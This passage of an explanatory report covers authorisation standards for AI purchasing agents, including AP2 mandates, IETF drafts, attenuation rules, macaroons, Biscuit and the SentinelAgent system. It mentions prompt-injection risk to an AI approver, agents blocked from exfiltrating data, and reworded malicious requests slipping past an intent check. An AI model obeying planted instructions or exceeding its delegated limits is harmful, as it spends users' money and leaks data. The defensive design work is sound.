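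The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) specifies how an assistant searches a catalogue and fills a basket, which AP2 doesn't cover. Google and more than 20 partners released UCP as an open standard in January 2026. Its draft *AP2 Mandates Extension* adds AP2's mandates.

Seller B and vendor A each publish a profile of the features they support. If both list the extension, the session locks, so neither company can return to an unprotected checkout. Seller B must then sign every version of the checkout it returns. Vendor A must verify that signature before showing the checkout to Ana, and seller B must refuse to complete the order without a checkout mandate. The final request contains the checkout mandate in its own field and the payment mandate inside the payment credential, which seller B passes to its payment company.

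If vendor A doesn't list the extension, no lock applies. A seller that wanted to require a mandate for every agent's order would need its own rule for rejecting agents that don't provide one.

Companies must also be able to verify a mandate after it has been stored and copied. Seller B, its payment company and the card network may each rewrite the same data with different spacing or a different field order, and changing even one space changes the hash. UCP therefore requires a standard way of writing out the data before anyone signs it, so that a company can reproduce the exact signed text months later.

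UCP's documentation also points out a contradiction in AP2 v0.2. The payment companies receive a hash of the checkout and could try to guess its contents unless the signed checkout includes something unpredictable. One passage in AP2 requires signature methods that add randomness, which rules out the popular Ed25519 method, but another accepts any method as long as the checkout contains enough random data. If two developers followed different passages, one's program would reject signatures made by the other's.

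Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for sellers, says that UCP checkout is live for eligible US merchants in Google's AI Mode and Gemini app, but those purchases may not carry mandates. According to AP2's FAQ, mandates will soon become critical, when users delegate purchases to agents.

### What version 0.2 leaves out

If Ana's assistant handed the search to a specialist ticket agent, AP2 version 0.2 would give it no rules for passing on her mandate. The protocol describes such delegation as conceptually possible but out of scope.

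AP2 only partly covers disputes. Suppose Ana tells her bank that she never wanted the ticket. The bank can compare the two closed mandates and their receipts if it can get them. The payment companies have the payment mandate, but the assistant or seller B has the checkout mandate, which shows what she bought. Version 0.2 has no automatic way to request the checkout mandate and doesn't set how long anyone must keep it. AP2 suggests that a future version could use the transaction's identifier to look it up.

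The protocol also leaves the assistant to work out which stored mandate fits a given checkout, and gives sellers no common language for stating what they need. A single open checkout mandate can't cover an order split across several checkouts, so if seller B had one of two tickets and seller C had the other, Ana would have to authorise the purchases separately.

### Platform control and per-action grants compared

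| | Platform control | Per-action grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The operator sets the rules, and its gateway allows or refuses each call. | The principal sets limits or approves the exact action, and each verifier decides whether the action fits. |
| Where the rule is | In the operator's policy service and account records. | In a signed document that the agent carries. |
| Time of the check | At every call that passes through the gateway, even one that only reads data. | When the agent asks to carry out the action. |
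| Later verification | The operator consults its logs, and outsiders have to trust them. | Anyone with the documents, the receipts and trusted public keys can repeat the checks. |
| At a vendor boundary | Control ends, and the next company applies its own rules. | The limits travel with the request, if the next company supports the format and trusts the signer. |
| Typical failures | Permissions that are too broad, shared keys, calls that bypass the gateway. | Limits that misstate the request, limit types the verifier doesn't know, lost documents, reuse of an open grant. |

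Ana's purchase can use both signed grants and platform control. Before the order leaves vendor A, vendor A's gateway can restrict which sellers the assistant contacts and monitor it for odd behaviour. The mandates then carry Ana's limits to seller B and the payment companies. Seller B can still use an OAuth token to control what the assistant does in Ana's account, such as reading her order history.

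Mastercard describes a similar combination on the seller's side. Its guide suggests separate OAuth scopes for browsing, changing a basket and checking out, and the seller validates the token on every request. At checkout, the seller also compares the basket with the customer's recorded purchase intent before taking payment. In the guide's sample code, which is labelled conceptual, that intent is registered with Mastercard under an identifier Mastercard issues, so this version of the check also relies on Mastercard's platform.

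The platform can also block a purchase that the signed document still permits. If Ana changes her mind on Thursday, her open mandates remain valid until Friday evening, and seller B may not know that she has cancelled. But the assistant can't complete the purchase without signing closed mandates, and if vendor A controls the code that gives access to the signing key, it can refuse to sign any more of them.

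## What other formats exist, and who is standardising them?

AP2 handles purchases, but Ana may also want her assistant to move a meeting, read a contract or cancel a subscription. Seven other proposals would cover almost any kind of action. They differ in who signs, what the signature covers and when they sign, and those choices determine what a service can learn from the document it receives. Each proposal is a draft by a single author, usually someone at a company that builds related technology.

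### Tokens that a server signs

*Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (Kumar, March 2026) proposed a new kind of token for agents. The developer of Ana's assistant would send a list of permissions to an authorisation server, and Ana would approve them on a consent page. A permission could include a limit, as in `payments:initiate:max_500`. The server would then sign a token that listed the permissions and identified Ana, the assistant and its developer. Any service could check the signature with the server's published key. But an automated policy could also approve the request before Ana saw the consent page, so the token wouldn't always show that she had agreed.

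The August version drops most of this. Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) uses existing OAuth components and adds no token fields of its own. Ana must log in to the server and approve the request herself. A policy can refuse or narrow the request, but it can't approve it for her. Each token requires proof of possession and is valid for only one service, so a token for seller B can't be used at seller C. For requests that cross company lines, Kumar points developers to the identity chaining described in section 2.

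*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol instead, although Hardt also edited the 2012 OAuth framework. He objects that OAuth gives a program an identity only at the server that registered it, so GitHub does not recognise an identifier issued by Google. In AAuth, every agent has an identifier under a web domain and signs every request. Any service can look up the agent's public key to verify the signature.

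Ana would also have a person server, an online service that represents her. If seller B has no authorisation server of its own, a request works like this:

1. The assistant sends seller B a signed request.
2. Seller B returns a signed token, addressed to Ana's person server, that describes the access it wants her to approve.
3. The assistant takes this token to the person server, which obtains Ana's consent and signs a second token for seller B.
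4. The assistant repeats its request with the second token. Seller B checks both signatures and applies its own rules.

AAuth has three other modes. Seller B can decide based on the assistant's identity alone, run its own approval page, or use an access server that deals directly with Ana's person server. Hardt designed the modes so that a seller could start with the simplest one without coordinating the change with anyone.

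The person server can also judge requests against a mission, a plain-language description of the task that the assistant proposes and Ana approves. It passes the mission, the history so far and the assistant's justification to a decision-maker, which may be a person or an AI system. This suits wishes that are hard to express as fixed limits, such as a seat away from the noisy bar. However, an AI decision-maker that reads the assistant's justification would be vulnerable to planted instructions. AP2 avoids this risk by keeping language models out of consent and checks. Seller B also can't repeat the judgement itself, so it has to rely on the person server.

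### Documents that the agent carries

Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, wants services to be able to check an agent's authority without contacting whoever issued it. The issuer is typically a registry of agents or the principal. It signs a verifiable credential, a standard kind of digital statement about a person or thing, with three required blocks. Ana's could look like this, in simplified form:

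```json
{
  "mandate": {
    "actions": ["book", "pay"],
    "purpose": "One concert ticket for Ana"
  },
  "constraints": {
    "max_transaction_value": { "value": 150, "currency": "USD" },
    "allowed_domains": { "value": ["seller-b.example", "seller-c.example"] }
  },
  "validity": {
    "not_before": "2026-10-12T09:00:00Z",
    "not_after": "2026-10-16T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

Once seller B has the issuer's public key, it can check the signature, the dates and the limits on its own. It must reject the envelope if it can't evaluate a limit, unless the issuer has marked that limit as optional. The envelope can also include an address for checking revocation, but the seller has to go online again to use it.

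The issuer can add finer rules, which Kroehl calls grants. Each one contains a hash of an action type (such as a payment in a particular asset), a list of limits, and an instruction to allow, hold or forbid the action. When the assistant makes a request, seller B hashes the action type and looks for matching rules. If any of them forbids the action, seller B refuses. Otherwise, it applies the first rule whose limits the request meets, and approves the request or leaves it pending accordingly. If no rule fits, it refuses. A seller that doesn't support these rules must reject the whole envelope, because using only the broader list of actions would let the assistant exceed the narrower limits.

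The hash leaves out the amount and the recipient. If it included them, each payment would count as a different action and need its own rule. So these are not per-action grants, despite the name, and Ana's envelope could authorise several purchases under $150 unless another rule limited their number.

Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, splits the same job among several signed documents:

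- The agent signs its own passport. This proves that it holds a particular key, but nothing about whom it represents.
- Ana signs a principal binding, which states that the agent may represent her. It lists the services that may rely on the binding and the kinds of authority it covers.
- Ana, or another issuer that the verifier accepts, signs a delegation with the agent's limits.
- Separate signed receipts record what the agent intended to do, what the policy check decided and what result somebody observed.

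An APS delegation must address seven subjects, and leaving one out makes it invalid. Scope, spending and time also appear in other formats. Depth limits how many times agents can pass the authority on, and values are rules that the agent must follow. Reputation caps the score that a service may credit to the agent. Reversibility sets how permanent an action may be, so Ana could permit a refundable ticket but not a final sale. Someone still has to classify each ticket correctly, and an unclassified action counts as irreversible.

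This gives a later investigator much more information than a token does. Pidlisnyi notes that a valid receipt doesn't prove that the seller really issued a ticket, or that the agent had no other way to act without leaving a record. The drawback is complexity. Version 04, dated 28 September, runs to more than 270 pages. It separates a mandatory core from optional features, and most of the material on how authority changes over time is optional.

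### Records that a person signs

Some actions are serious enough that a company wants a person to approve each one. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to release a $2.4 million bank transfer. The company's policy requires two approvers. Each signs a record with a key that the approval service's operator doesn't have, so the operator can't forge an approval. The record includes a hash of the exact transfer and of the policy in force. It also identifies the service that should act on it. In the example, the record expires after 15 minutes.

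The system that will make the transfer checks the signatures and must record that it has used the approval, so that nobody can use it again. Keeping that record requires a live database, because a signed document can't show whether anyone has already acted on it. The approvals and the record of their use then go into a receipt that an auditor can check offline.

The approver's software must build the on-screen text from the transfer itself, not from a description the agent supplies. The basic receipt doesn't prove that it did. An optional extension provides evidence of what the software prepared for display, but it can't show that the approver understood it. The receipt also doesn't prove who the approver was, because a separate directory links keys to people.

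These EMILIA Protocol (EP) receipts come close to a per-action grant, but Schrock regards them as evidence and leaves the decision to an authorisation server. If Ana approved a particular seat this way, seller B could verify her approval but would still need the server's permission to proceed.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign before the agent starts work. It addresses the risk that the company between the user and the service, which for Ana is vendor A, might give the assistant different instructions from the ones she approved. To make this detectable, vendor A shows Ana its instructions and the proposed limits. She signs a receipt that lists the allowed and forbidden actions and contains a hash of the instructions. The receipt then goes into an append-only log, a record whose operator can add entries but can't change old ones without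 detection. If vendor A later edits the instructions, their hash will no longer match the one in the receipt.

The receipt can also contain a measurement of the model and its configuration. If vendor A substitutes another model, the assistant must stop. Ana must approve again even after a routine update, so a vendor that updates often could send her frequent requests.

Nelson also addresses how to choose the limits. The agent first attempts the task in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real resources, and the software records everything the agent tries to reach. Ana then reviews a plain-language list and signs only what she accepts. A practice run may not reveal everything the real task needs, but it gives her something more concrete than a blank permission form.

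This protocol would help seller B less. The agent, or the software that runs it, checks the receipt before each action, and Nelson leaves trust between the agent and outside services to other standards. Seller B could read the receipt too, but would learn more about vendor A's conduct than about whether to accept an order.

### A record of the platform's decision

*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a format that doesn't require the user to sign anything. It builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF architecture for signed statements and public records of them. A policy gateway like those in section 2 signs a permit before it sends an agent's request. The permit records the policy and whether the gateway allowed the request, denied it or asked for further checks. It also contains a hash of the request,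 computed after the software removes passwords, timestamps and tracking numbers.

After sending an allowed request, the gateway signs a second record with hashes of what it sent and what came back. An auditor compares the request hashes in the two records to see whether the request changed after approval. The current software from Munoz's company, Keel API, copies the first hash into the second record, so the two would match even if the request had changed. Munoz reports that a separate check on the managed route blocks altered requests before they leave, but an outsider can't confirm that from the matching hashes.

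The permit makes a platform's log harder to alter without being noticed. It doesn't give seller B a signature from Ana or any evidence that vendor A's policy reflected her wishes. The gateway's operator may also run the log, so an outsider may depend on one company for both the gateway and the log.

### How mature the drafts are

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. The IETF does not endorse individual drafts, and they expire after six months unless the author posts a new version. A working group can adopt a draft, but it remains a work in progress until the group and the IETF's reviewers approve it.

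The versions below date from June to September 2026.

| Format | Author and affiliation | Version and date | Implementation | Working-group status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAP | Kumar, Orchestrum Technologies | 02, 30 August | Grantex, which does not yet conform | Individual draft, aimed at the OAuth group |
| AAuth | Hardt, Hellō | 10, August | None named in the protocol overview | Individual draft, group "TBD" |
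| AAE | Kroehl, CryptoKRI | 02, September | In production since March, by the author's account | Individual draft |
| APS | Pidlisnyi, Agent Passport System | 04, 28 September | Open-source software with gaps that the author lists | Individual draft |
| EP receipts | Schrock, EMILIA Protocol | 12, 16 August | Formal models and a conformance suite | Individual draft |
| Delegation Receipt Protocol | Nelson, Authproof | 10, 13 June | Open-source toolkit and a hosted service | Individual draft, presented to the SCITT group |
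| SCITT permit profile | Munoz, Keel API | 01, July | Keel software, which lacks the required signature format | Individual draft, written for SCITT |

Some labels on these documents make them look more official than they are. Kumar put the OAuth working group's formal name at the top of DAAP, and Schrock and Hardt give "Standards Track" as their drafts' intended status, but authors choose those labels themselves. The IETF's tracker listed Kumar's March version and Schrock's version 11 as individual drafts, and an early version of Hardt's protocol also had no publication stream, the route to formal publication. Nelson described his proposal as an individual submission when he introduced it on the SCITT mailing list.

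A design with a high version number can still be changing. Schrock posted version 12 one week after version 11, and version 12 added a field that version 10 mentioned in its abstract but left out of its example.

Grantex issues tokens that contain a fingerprint of the agent's key, but Kumar himself reports that the services it protects don't yet check that the agent holds the key. For now, a thief could use such a token as if it were a bearer token. Kroehl's claim of a production deployment is harder to assess without independent figures on how many agents or services use it.

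Other drafts address many of the same problems, and some have already expired. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) was last revised on 7 February, and the IETF's tracker now lists it as expired. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), dated July, describes a different protocol with the same acronym. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) offers another combination of agent identities, permissions and delegation chains, and its May version will expire on 15 November unless it is updated. A seller that committed to one of these formats in the spring could easily have picked one that its author has since abandoned or rewritten.

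Pidlisnyi found that no IETF working group had a charter for agent identity or authorisation in late September. The existing WIMSE group deals with the identity of running software and has one document specific to agents. The charter for the proposed DAWN group would exclude identity management for agents. Another proposed group, agentproto, would reuse existing identity and authorisation components rather than define new ones. The OAuth group can still discuss agents, as it did at its September meetings, but new grant formats have no obvious group to adopt them.

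### The FIDO Alliance, NIST and China

The FIDO Alliance has more commercial backing. It developed the standards behind passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The group will work on how people can delegate actions to agents without sharing their credentials, and how services can distinguish a user's actions from an agent's.

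The Alliance's Payments Technical Working Group is developing specifications for purchases by agents. Its chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, which are competing card networks. Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. The group will evaluate both and develop them further, so the final specification may differ from the versions described in section 3. The FIDO Alliance's undated overview, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, describes the work of both groups as still under way.

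The identity company Proof also plans to submit x401 to the authentication group, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. x401 lets a service ask an agent to prove who authorised its actions. Proof presents it as a complement to AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Neither its February concept paper nor its later post on the replies defines a grant format that a seller could adopt. Kroehl describes AAE as aligned with NIST's requirements, but that is Kroehl's own assessment, not an approval by NIST.

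China has announced its first national standard for connecting AI agents, according to Biometric Update, which cites the South China Morning Post. The standard, "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection", has seven parts and includes a single framework for managing agents' identities. Its reported aims include secure interaction across domains, which would help with the first condition for portability, knowing whose key signed a request. A shared identity framework doesn't by itself let Ana state a $150 limit, and the news report doesn't mention a way to set one. If the framework applies only in China, foreign agents and sellers would also have to find their own way to connect to it.

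### Signs of convergence

The formats increasingly use the same components. Most write data as JSON, a common text format, and compute hashes with SHA-256. Six of the seven use or recommend the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules for writing out JSON before hashing it. AAE and APS require Ed25519 signatures. Nelson recommends them for new systems, and Munoz requires software to support the family of algorithms that includes Ed25519.

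The documents share components but aren't interchangeable. DAAP and AAuth use JSON Web Tokens, the usual format for signed tokens in OAuth. AAE puts a verifiable credential inside a signed wrapper, and APS defines its own records. The SCITT profile requires a binary signature format that none of the others uses as its main format. A program written to read one of these documents will reject the rest before it reads Ana's limits.

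The formats also hash the same action differently. Suppose the action is buying the seat in row 14 for $138. Schrock's method would hash the complete action, including the price. Kroehl's would add a fixed label and hash only the type of action, and Munoz's would hash the request after removing certain fields. Correct implementations of the three methods would produce different digests, and nobody could tell from the digests that they concerned the same ticket. Schrock acknowledges the problem and requires a separate, agreed mapping between formats before a verifier compares actions. Without one, the verifier must not treat the actions as matching.

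Kumar's rewrite is the clearest evidence that the designs themselves are converging. In March, DAAP had its own token fields and permissions list, and it allowed only one signature algorithm, which AAE doesn't allow. By the end of August, Kumar had concluded that agents "do not justify replacing OAuth". APS now includes instructions for importing the identity-assertion grants described in section 2, and Schrock expects OAuth servers to be able to use EP receipts as evidence. Hardt remains an exception, but AAuth signs requests with HTTP Message Signatures, the standard that the OAuth group discussed in September.

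Regulators may push in the same direction. Kroehl cites Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in May 2026, which recommends that authorisations be limited in scope and time, be non-transferable, and give an agent no more authority than the person granting them has. Almost any of the seven formats could meet these recommendations, so agreeing on them doesn't settle which document a seller should accept.

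Interoperability tests would be stronger evidence, but most available tests cover only one format at a time. Pidlisnyi and Schrock both publish test material that developers can use to check their software against the specification. Passing these tests doesn't show that a seller using EP receipts could accept an APS delegation. Most of the software in the table also comes from the author's own company or project.

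If the proposals converge on OAuth, agents may become easier to connect, but grants may still not be portable between vendors. Under Kumar's August design, the assistant would follow the same procedure at sellers B and C but would need a separate token for each, signed by a server that seller trusts.

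## Can one agent pass authority to another without increasing it?

Ana's assistant might delegate some of the work. Suppose vendor E runs an agent that specialises in concert tickets. Ana's assistant asks this agent to find and buy the ticket for no more than $120, so that the assistant can decide whether to buy a more expensive seat. Seller B then has to work out whether Ana's permission covers an order from an agent she has never heard of.

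Agents can divide up a task. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a proposal from Accenture Labs, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) describe a coordinating agent that plans a holiday in Paris and leaves the flights, hotel, restaurants and local transport to specialist agents. The agent that books the rental car doesn't need to know about the hotel. But each handover brings in another party that might exceed its authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone else. A grant therefore has to state whether its holder may pass it on, and how far.

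### The attenuation rule

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Take a parent grant with a set of permitted actions S, a budget b, an expiry time t and a number d of further handovers. A child grant made from it must satisfy four conditions:

S′ ⊆ S,  b′ ≤ b,  t′ ≤ t,  d′ ≤ d

Primed symbols belong to the child, and ⊆ means "is a subset of". In practice, each handover has to lower d by at least one, or the limit on handovers would never take effect.

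| | Ana's grant to her assistant | The assistant's grant to the ticket agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Buy one ticket for the concert from seller B or C | Buy one ticket for the concert from seller B |
| Budget | $150 | $120 |
| Expiry | Friday 18:00 | Friday 12:00 |
| Further handovers | 1 | 0 |

If the ticket agent's grant ran until Saturday, it would break the rule, even with the smaller budget. Since no grant in a chain can be wider than the one before it, the last can't be wider than the first. Seller B can check a chain of any length by comparing each grant with the previous one.

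No agent in the chain can expand the authority it was given. If the ticket agent finds the seat in row 14 for $138, which its grant doesn't cover, it has to ask Ana's assistant for a new one. In Subramanian and Sengupta's holiday example, the user gives the coordinator a $5,000 budget, and the coordinator gives the flight agent $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. After the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the permissions to hold and issues permissions to pay, with more precise amounts.

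The rule applies to each child separately, so the assistant could give $120 to each of two ticket agents, which could spend $240 between them. Section 8 covers shared limits.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for an intermediary to give someone limited access. Ana's assistant could relay all the ticket agent's requests to seller B, which adds delay and requires the assistant to stay online. It could ask a server to issue the ticket agent a narrower credential. Or it could make the narrower credential itself, without contacting anyone.

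### Token exchange: a server issues each token

OAuth takes the server route. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a proposed internet standard from January 2020, specify how a program trades one token for another at an authorisation server. Ana's purchase could go like this:

1. The assistant gets a token for calling the ticket agent and sends it along with the request.
2. The ticket agent presents that token and its own credentials to the authorisation server, and asks for a token for seller B.
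3. The server checks both, applies its own policy and signs a new token.
4. Seller B checks the server's signature.

The new token identifies Ana as the user and lists the agents as actors, with the current one on the outside:

```json
{
  "sub": "Ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "vendor E's ticket agent",
    "act": { "sub": "vendor A's assistant" }
  }
}
```

This shows Seller B who handled the request, but not that the limit fell from $150 to $120. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that the earlier actors in the list are for information only. The standard has no common rules for extending or checking the list. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, likewise found no consistent way to represent the relationships between actors across different kinds of OAuth token.

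No one signs the individual steps either. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an analysis sent to the OAuth working group's mailing list, describes how an attacker could combine steps from two or more genuine tokens into a chain that never happened. The server's signature only stops anyone from altering a finished token, so seller B depends on the server to spot a false chain before signing it.

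The June version of Prasad and colleagues' draft offers two kinds of evidence. In a "declared" chain, the server attests to the path. In a "verified" chain, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and a running cryptographic record links the steps. Either kind can disclose the full path, part of it or only the current agent. If seller B refused orders that had passed through a certain vendor, it would need to see enough of the path to check for that vendor. The draft does not cover business rules, so even a verified chain shows only who passed the work on, not whether they narrowed Ana's limits. The document is an individual draft that expires on 17 December 2026.

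To check the token, seller B needs to trust the server that signed it. If that server is seller B's own, it has to recognise agents from both vendor A and vendor E. The ticket agent would need a separate token for seller C, as with other OAuth tokens.

### Macaroons: anyone can add a limit, but only one service can check it

With a macaroon, the assistant can narrow the permission itself. The design, which came mostly from researchers at Google, uses HMAC, a method of hashing a message together with a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce the right digest. Suppose seller B's server issues a macaroon to Ana's assistant:

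1. The server chooses a secret root key K and an identifier, and calculates s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).
2. It adds Ana's limit, using the last result as the key: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "price ≤ 150"). The assistant receives the identifier, the limit and s₁, but not K or s₀.
3. The assistant adds a limit of its own: s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "price ≤ 120"). It sends the ticket agent the identifier, both limits and s₂.
4. When the order arrives, seller B repeats the calculation from K, compares the result with s₂, and tests the order against both limits.

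The ticket agent can't remove the $120 limit, because it would need s₁, which it can't feasibly compute from s₂. It could add "price ≤ 500", but the $120 limit would still apply, since an order has to satisfy every limit on the list. Seller B doesn't have to compare the child with its parent, because adding a limit can't widen the permission. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for such a scheme and analyses several versions of it.

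A limit can also require fresh proof from another company. Ana's assistant could, for example, require her wallet service to confirm that she is logged in:

1. The assistant creates a new key for the proof and encrypts two copies of it, one for the wallet service and one that seller B can open while checking the macaroon.
2. The wallet service confirms that Ana is logged in and uses the key to make a second macaroon as its proof.
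3. The ticket agent binds the proof to the original macaroon and sends both to seller B. The binding prevents a dishonest site that receives the proof from using it with another macaroon.

Seller B needs no relationship with the wallet service, although the assistant does.

Macaroons are hard to use between vendors because checking one requires the root key K, and anyone who has K can also forge one. Seller B therefore has to keep K to itself, so seller C can't verify the macaroon. If they shared K, either could make up permissions for use at the other. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and outline a public-key version that removes it.

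Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so a thief can use one within its remaining limits unless one of those limits requires proof from the rightful holder. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them, though ordinary OAuth fields such as scope and expiry can serve as limits.

### Biscuit and UCAN: a stranger can check the chain

The hosting company Clever Cloud originally developed the Biscuit token format. Its *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes the format as the macaroon design rebuilt with public-key cryptography. The issuer signs a first block of limits with its private key. That block also contains a one-time public key, and the token carries the matching private key. The assistant signs a second block with this private key, adds a new one-time key for the next holder, and destroys the old one. It can do this offline. If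 anyone changes or removes a block, the signature check fails.

According to the Biscuit specification, a verifier needs only the original issuer's public key. If Ana's wallet issued the token, sellers B and C could both check it, and neither could use the public key to forge another. They would still need a reason to believe the key was hers, which section 7 covers.

Macaroons have no set language for limits, so developers have to invent their own way to write and test them. Clever Cloud found this hard to work with and gave Biscuit a logic language based on Datalog, which is used to query databases. The assistant's limit could look like this:

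```
check if price($p), $p <= 120
```

An order has to pass every check in the token. Both sellers will read the comparison the same way, but they still have to agree on whether `price` includes the booking fee.

The one-time keys don't identify the agents that used them. Seller B could see that somebody had lowered the limit to $120, but not that it was vendor A's assistant. Token exchange, by contrast, lists the agents but not their limits. Biscuit is also a bearer token. A holder can seal one so that nobody can narrow it further, but sealing doesn't stop a thief from copying it.

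UCAN, short for User-Controlled Authorization Network, records both the limits and the parties. Each transfer of authority is a separate signed document that identifies the giver and receiver by their public keys. Seller B checks that the receiver in one document is the giver in the next, then checks the signatures and limits. The ticket agent signs its order with its own key, and this signature serves as proof of possession.

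Biscuit is more mature as software than most of the formats in section 4. The Eclipse Foundation, the open-source body that hosts the project, lists version 6.0.0 from June 2025 and libraries for four programming languages besides the Rust original. Biscuit is therefore practical for developers to use, but we can't tell from this whether unrelated companies accept each other's tokens.

### The precedent of the 1990s

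The idea behind UCAN goes back to the 1990s. SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) certificates let the holder of one key grant a permission to another key and specify whether the recipient could pass it on. A seller could have checked a chain of these certificates without knowing the people or programs in it.

In 2014 Birgisson and colleagues found that flexible certificate systems like SPKI had seen little use in cloud services. They listed computationally heavy cryptography, the need for companies to coordinate and to make identities public, and complicated software as possible reasons, without choosing between them. They were promoting an alternative, macaroons, and hadn't studied why companies turned SPKI down, so these are informed guesses. They conceded that macaroons' only real advantages over such systems were efficiency and ease of adoption.

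Slow cryptography is a weaker explanation now. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) cites a Biscuit-based design by Prakash that verifies a token in 0.049 milliseconds. Even with faster computers, however, companies still need to coordinate, and unrelated vendors have no obvious way to do that.

### What SentinelAgent tested

Patil's own system is meant for government work that passes between agencies and contractors. Each of its delegation tokens contains an identifier, the agents that give and receive authority, a set of permitted actions σ, the intent of the task, the policies that apply, an expiry time, a hash of the parent token and a signature. A chain of tokens must meet three conditions:

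1. It starts with a human user.
2. The receiver in each token is the giver in the next.
3. Each token after the first contains the hash of its parent.

Attenuation requires each child token to permit only actions that its parent permits (σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ). A central program, the Delegation Authority Service, checks this before it signs the child token. The token has no budget field, so Ana's $120 limit would have to be part of the description of a permitted action.

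Attenuation is one of six properties that the system enforces by fixed rules. The others keep the original policies in force, let an auditor trace the chain, contain the damage after a violation, and restrict agents to listed API calls and listed types of output. In Patil's example, an agent that helps process disability benefits may read records. When the agent tries to send data outside, the system blocks the call because it isn't on the list. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the system also blocks because that type of output isn't listed.

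The seventh property is that a subtask still serves the user's original goal. Checking this depends partly on a language model, which judges whether the subtask contradicts the goal. Keyword lists can override the model's judgment in either direction. Patil argues that fixed rules can't decide this, because the same words may describe a legitimate task or a harmful one. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean community support or selling the data to insurers.

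The main test used 516 scripted scenarios, 150 of them attacks. The full system stopped every attack and blocked none of the 366 legitimate requests. The check on API calls stopped 130 of the attacks by itself, and the check on outputs stopped the other 20. With an off-the-shelf model, the intent check caught only 20 attacks, all of which the other checks would also have stopped.

Patil then trained the model on 190 examples and reports that it detected 88.3% of malicious requests in cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from training. The paper gives the same 88.3% for the 150 scripted attacks, but no whole number out of 150 comes to that percentage, so the figure was probably carried over from the cross-validation. In Patil's test of carefully reworded malicious requests, the intent check caught 3 of 23.

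The perfect overall score is weaker evidence than it looks because Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges constructing the attack categories so that at least one check could catch each of them. The system also blocked 45 attacks on its protocol from a separate test that Patil calls independent. The combined total of adversarial tests is 120 in the paper's text but 119 in a table. An automated check of about 2.7 million possible states of the design found no violation of the six fixed rules. That is good evidence that the design's logic is sound, though a bug in the software could still cause a violation.

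The central service signs every token with HMAC, so a verifier must either have the service's secret key or ask the service. Patil calls the service "a single point of trust". A group of agencies could agree to rely on one such service, but Ana, the two agent vendors and seller B don't share one.

### Comparing one limit with another

A central service can test whether one set of actions is a subset of another because it keeps the list of actions. Across vendors, the same test may have no clear answer. Suppose Ana's grant allows a seat in "the stalls" and the ticket agent's grant allows "rows 1 to 20". The second grant stays within the first only if all those rows are in the stalls, so seller B needs a plan of the hall to check. Subramanian and Sengupta want services to verify that every step in a chain narrows the authority, but concede in a footnote that the method for doing so is "domain-specific".

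Otsuka and colleagues consider the lack of a shared way to compare scopes a general obstacle. Without one, services can't automatically reject a step that widens the permission. They also found, in April 2026, that no widely deployed token format carried an explicit delegation chain that a service could verify cryptographically. Biscuit and UCAN show that such a chain is technically possible, so the finding mainly reflects a lack of adoption.

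Macaroons and Biscuit avoid part of the comparison problem because each new limit adds to the earlier ones. Seller B can check that the seat is in the stalls and then that it is in rows 1 to 20, without knowing how the two areas overlap. Seller B still has to understand both descriptions, which section 6 discusses.

A delegation chain can narrow permissions correctly at every step and still grant the wrong ones. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a model may choose the scope of a delegated permission, while the cryptography only stops later agents from expanding that scope.

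## Does a grant keep its meaning on another vendor's system?

A service can check a grant correctly and still allow something the principal ruled out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives an example with email. A user lets an agent send one summary, S, to Alice. The agent's software records this as a policy that permits only S as the content and only Alice as the recipient. But when the system issues a credential for the mail service, it reduces the policy to a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential genuine and would let the agent send S to Bob.

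Nothing the mail service received mentions Alice, so the service hasn't made a mistake. Checking the signature more carefully wouldn't recover the missing limits on recipient and content. Either the service has to receive those limits in a form it can check, or another component has to enforce them before the request reaches the service.

### A condition for preserving limits

The survey expresses the requirement as a condition:

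α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the policy the user approved.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy.
- E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them.
- α translates those effects into the policy's terms. For example, it turns a call containing an address and an attachment into "send S to Alice".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits.

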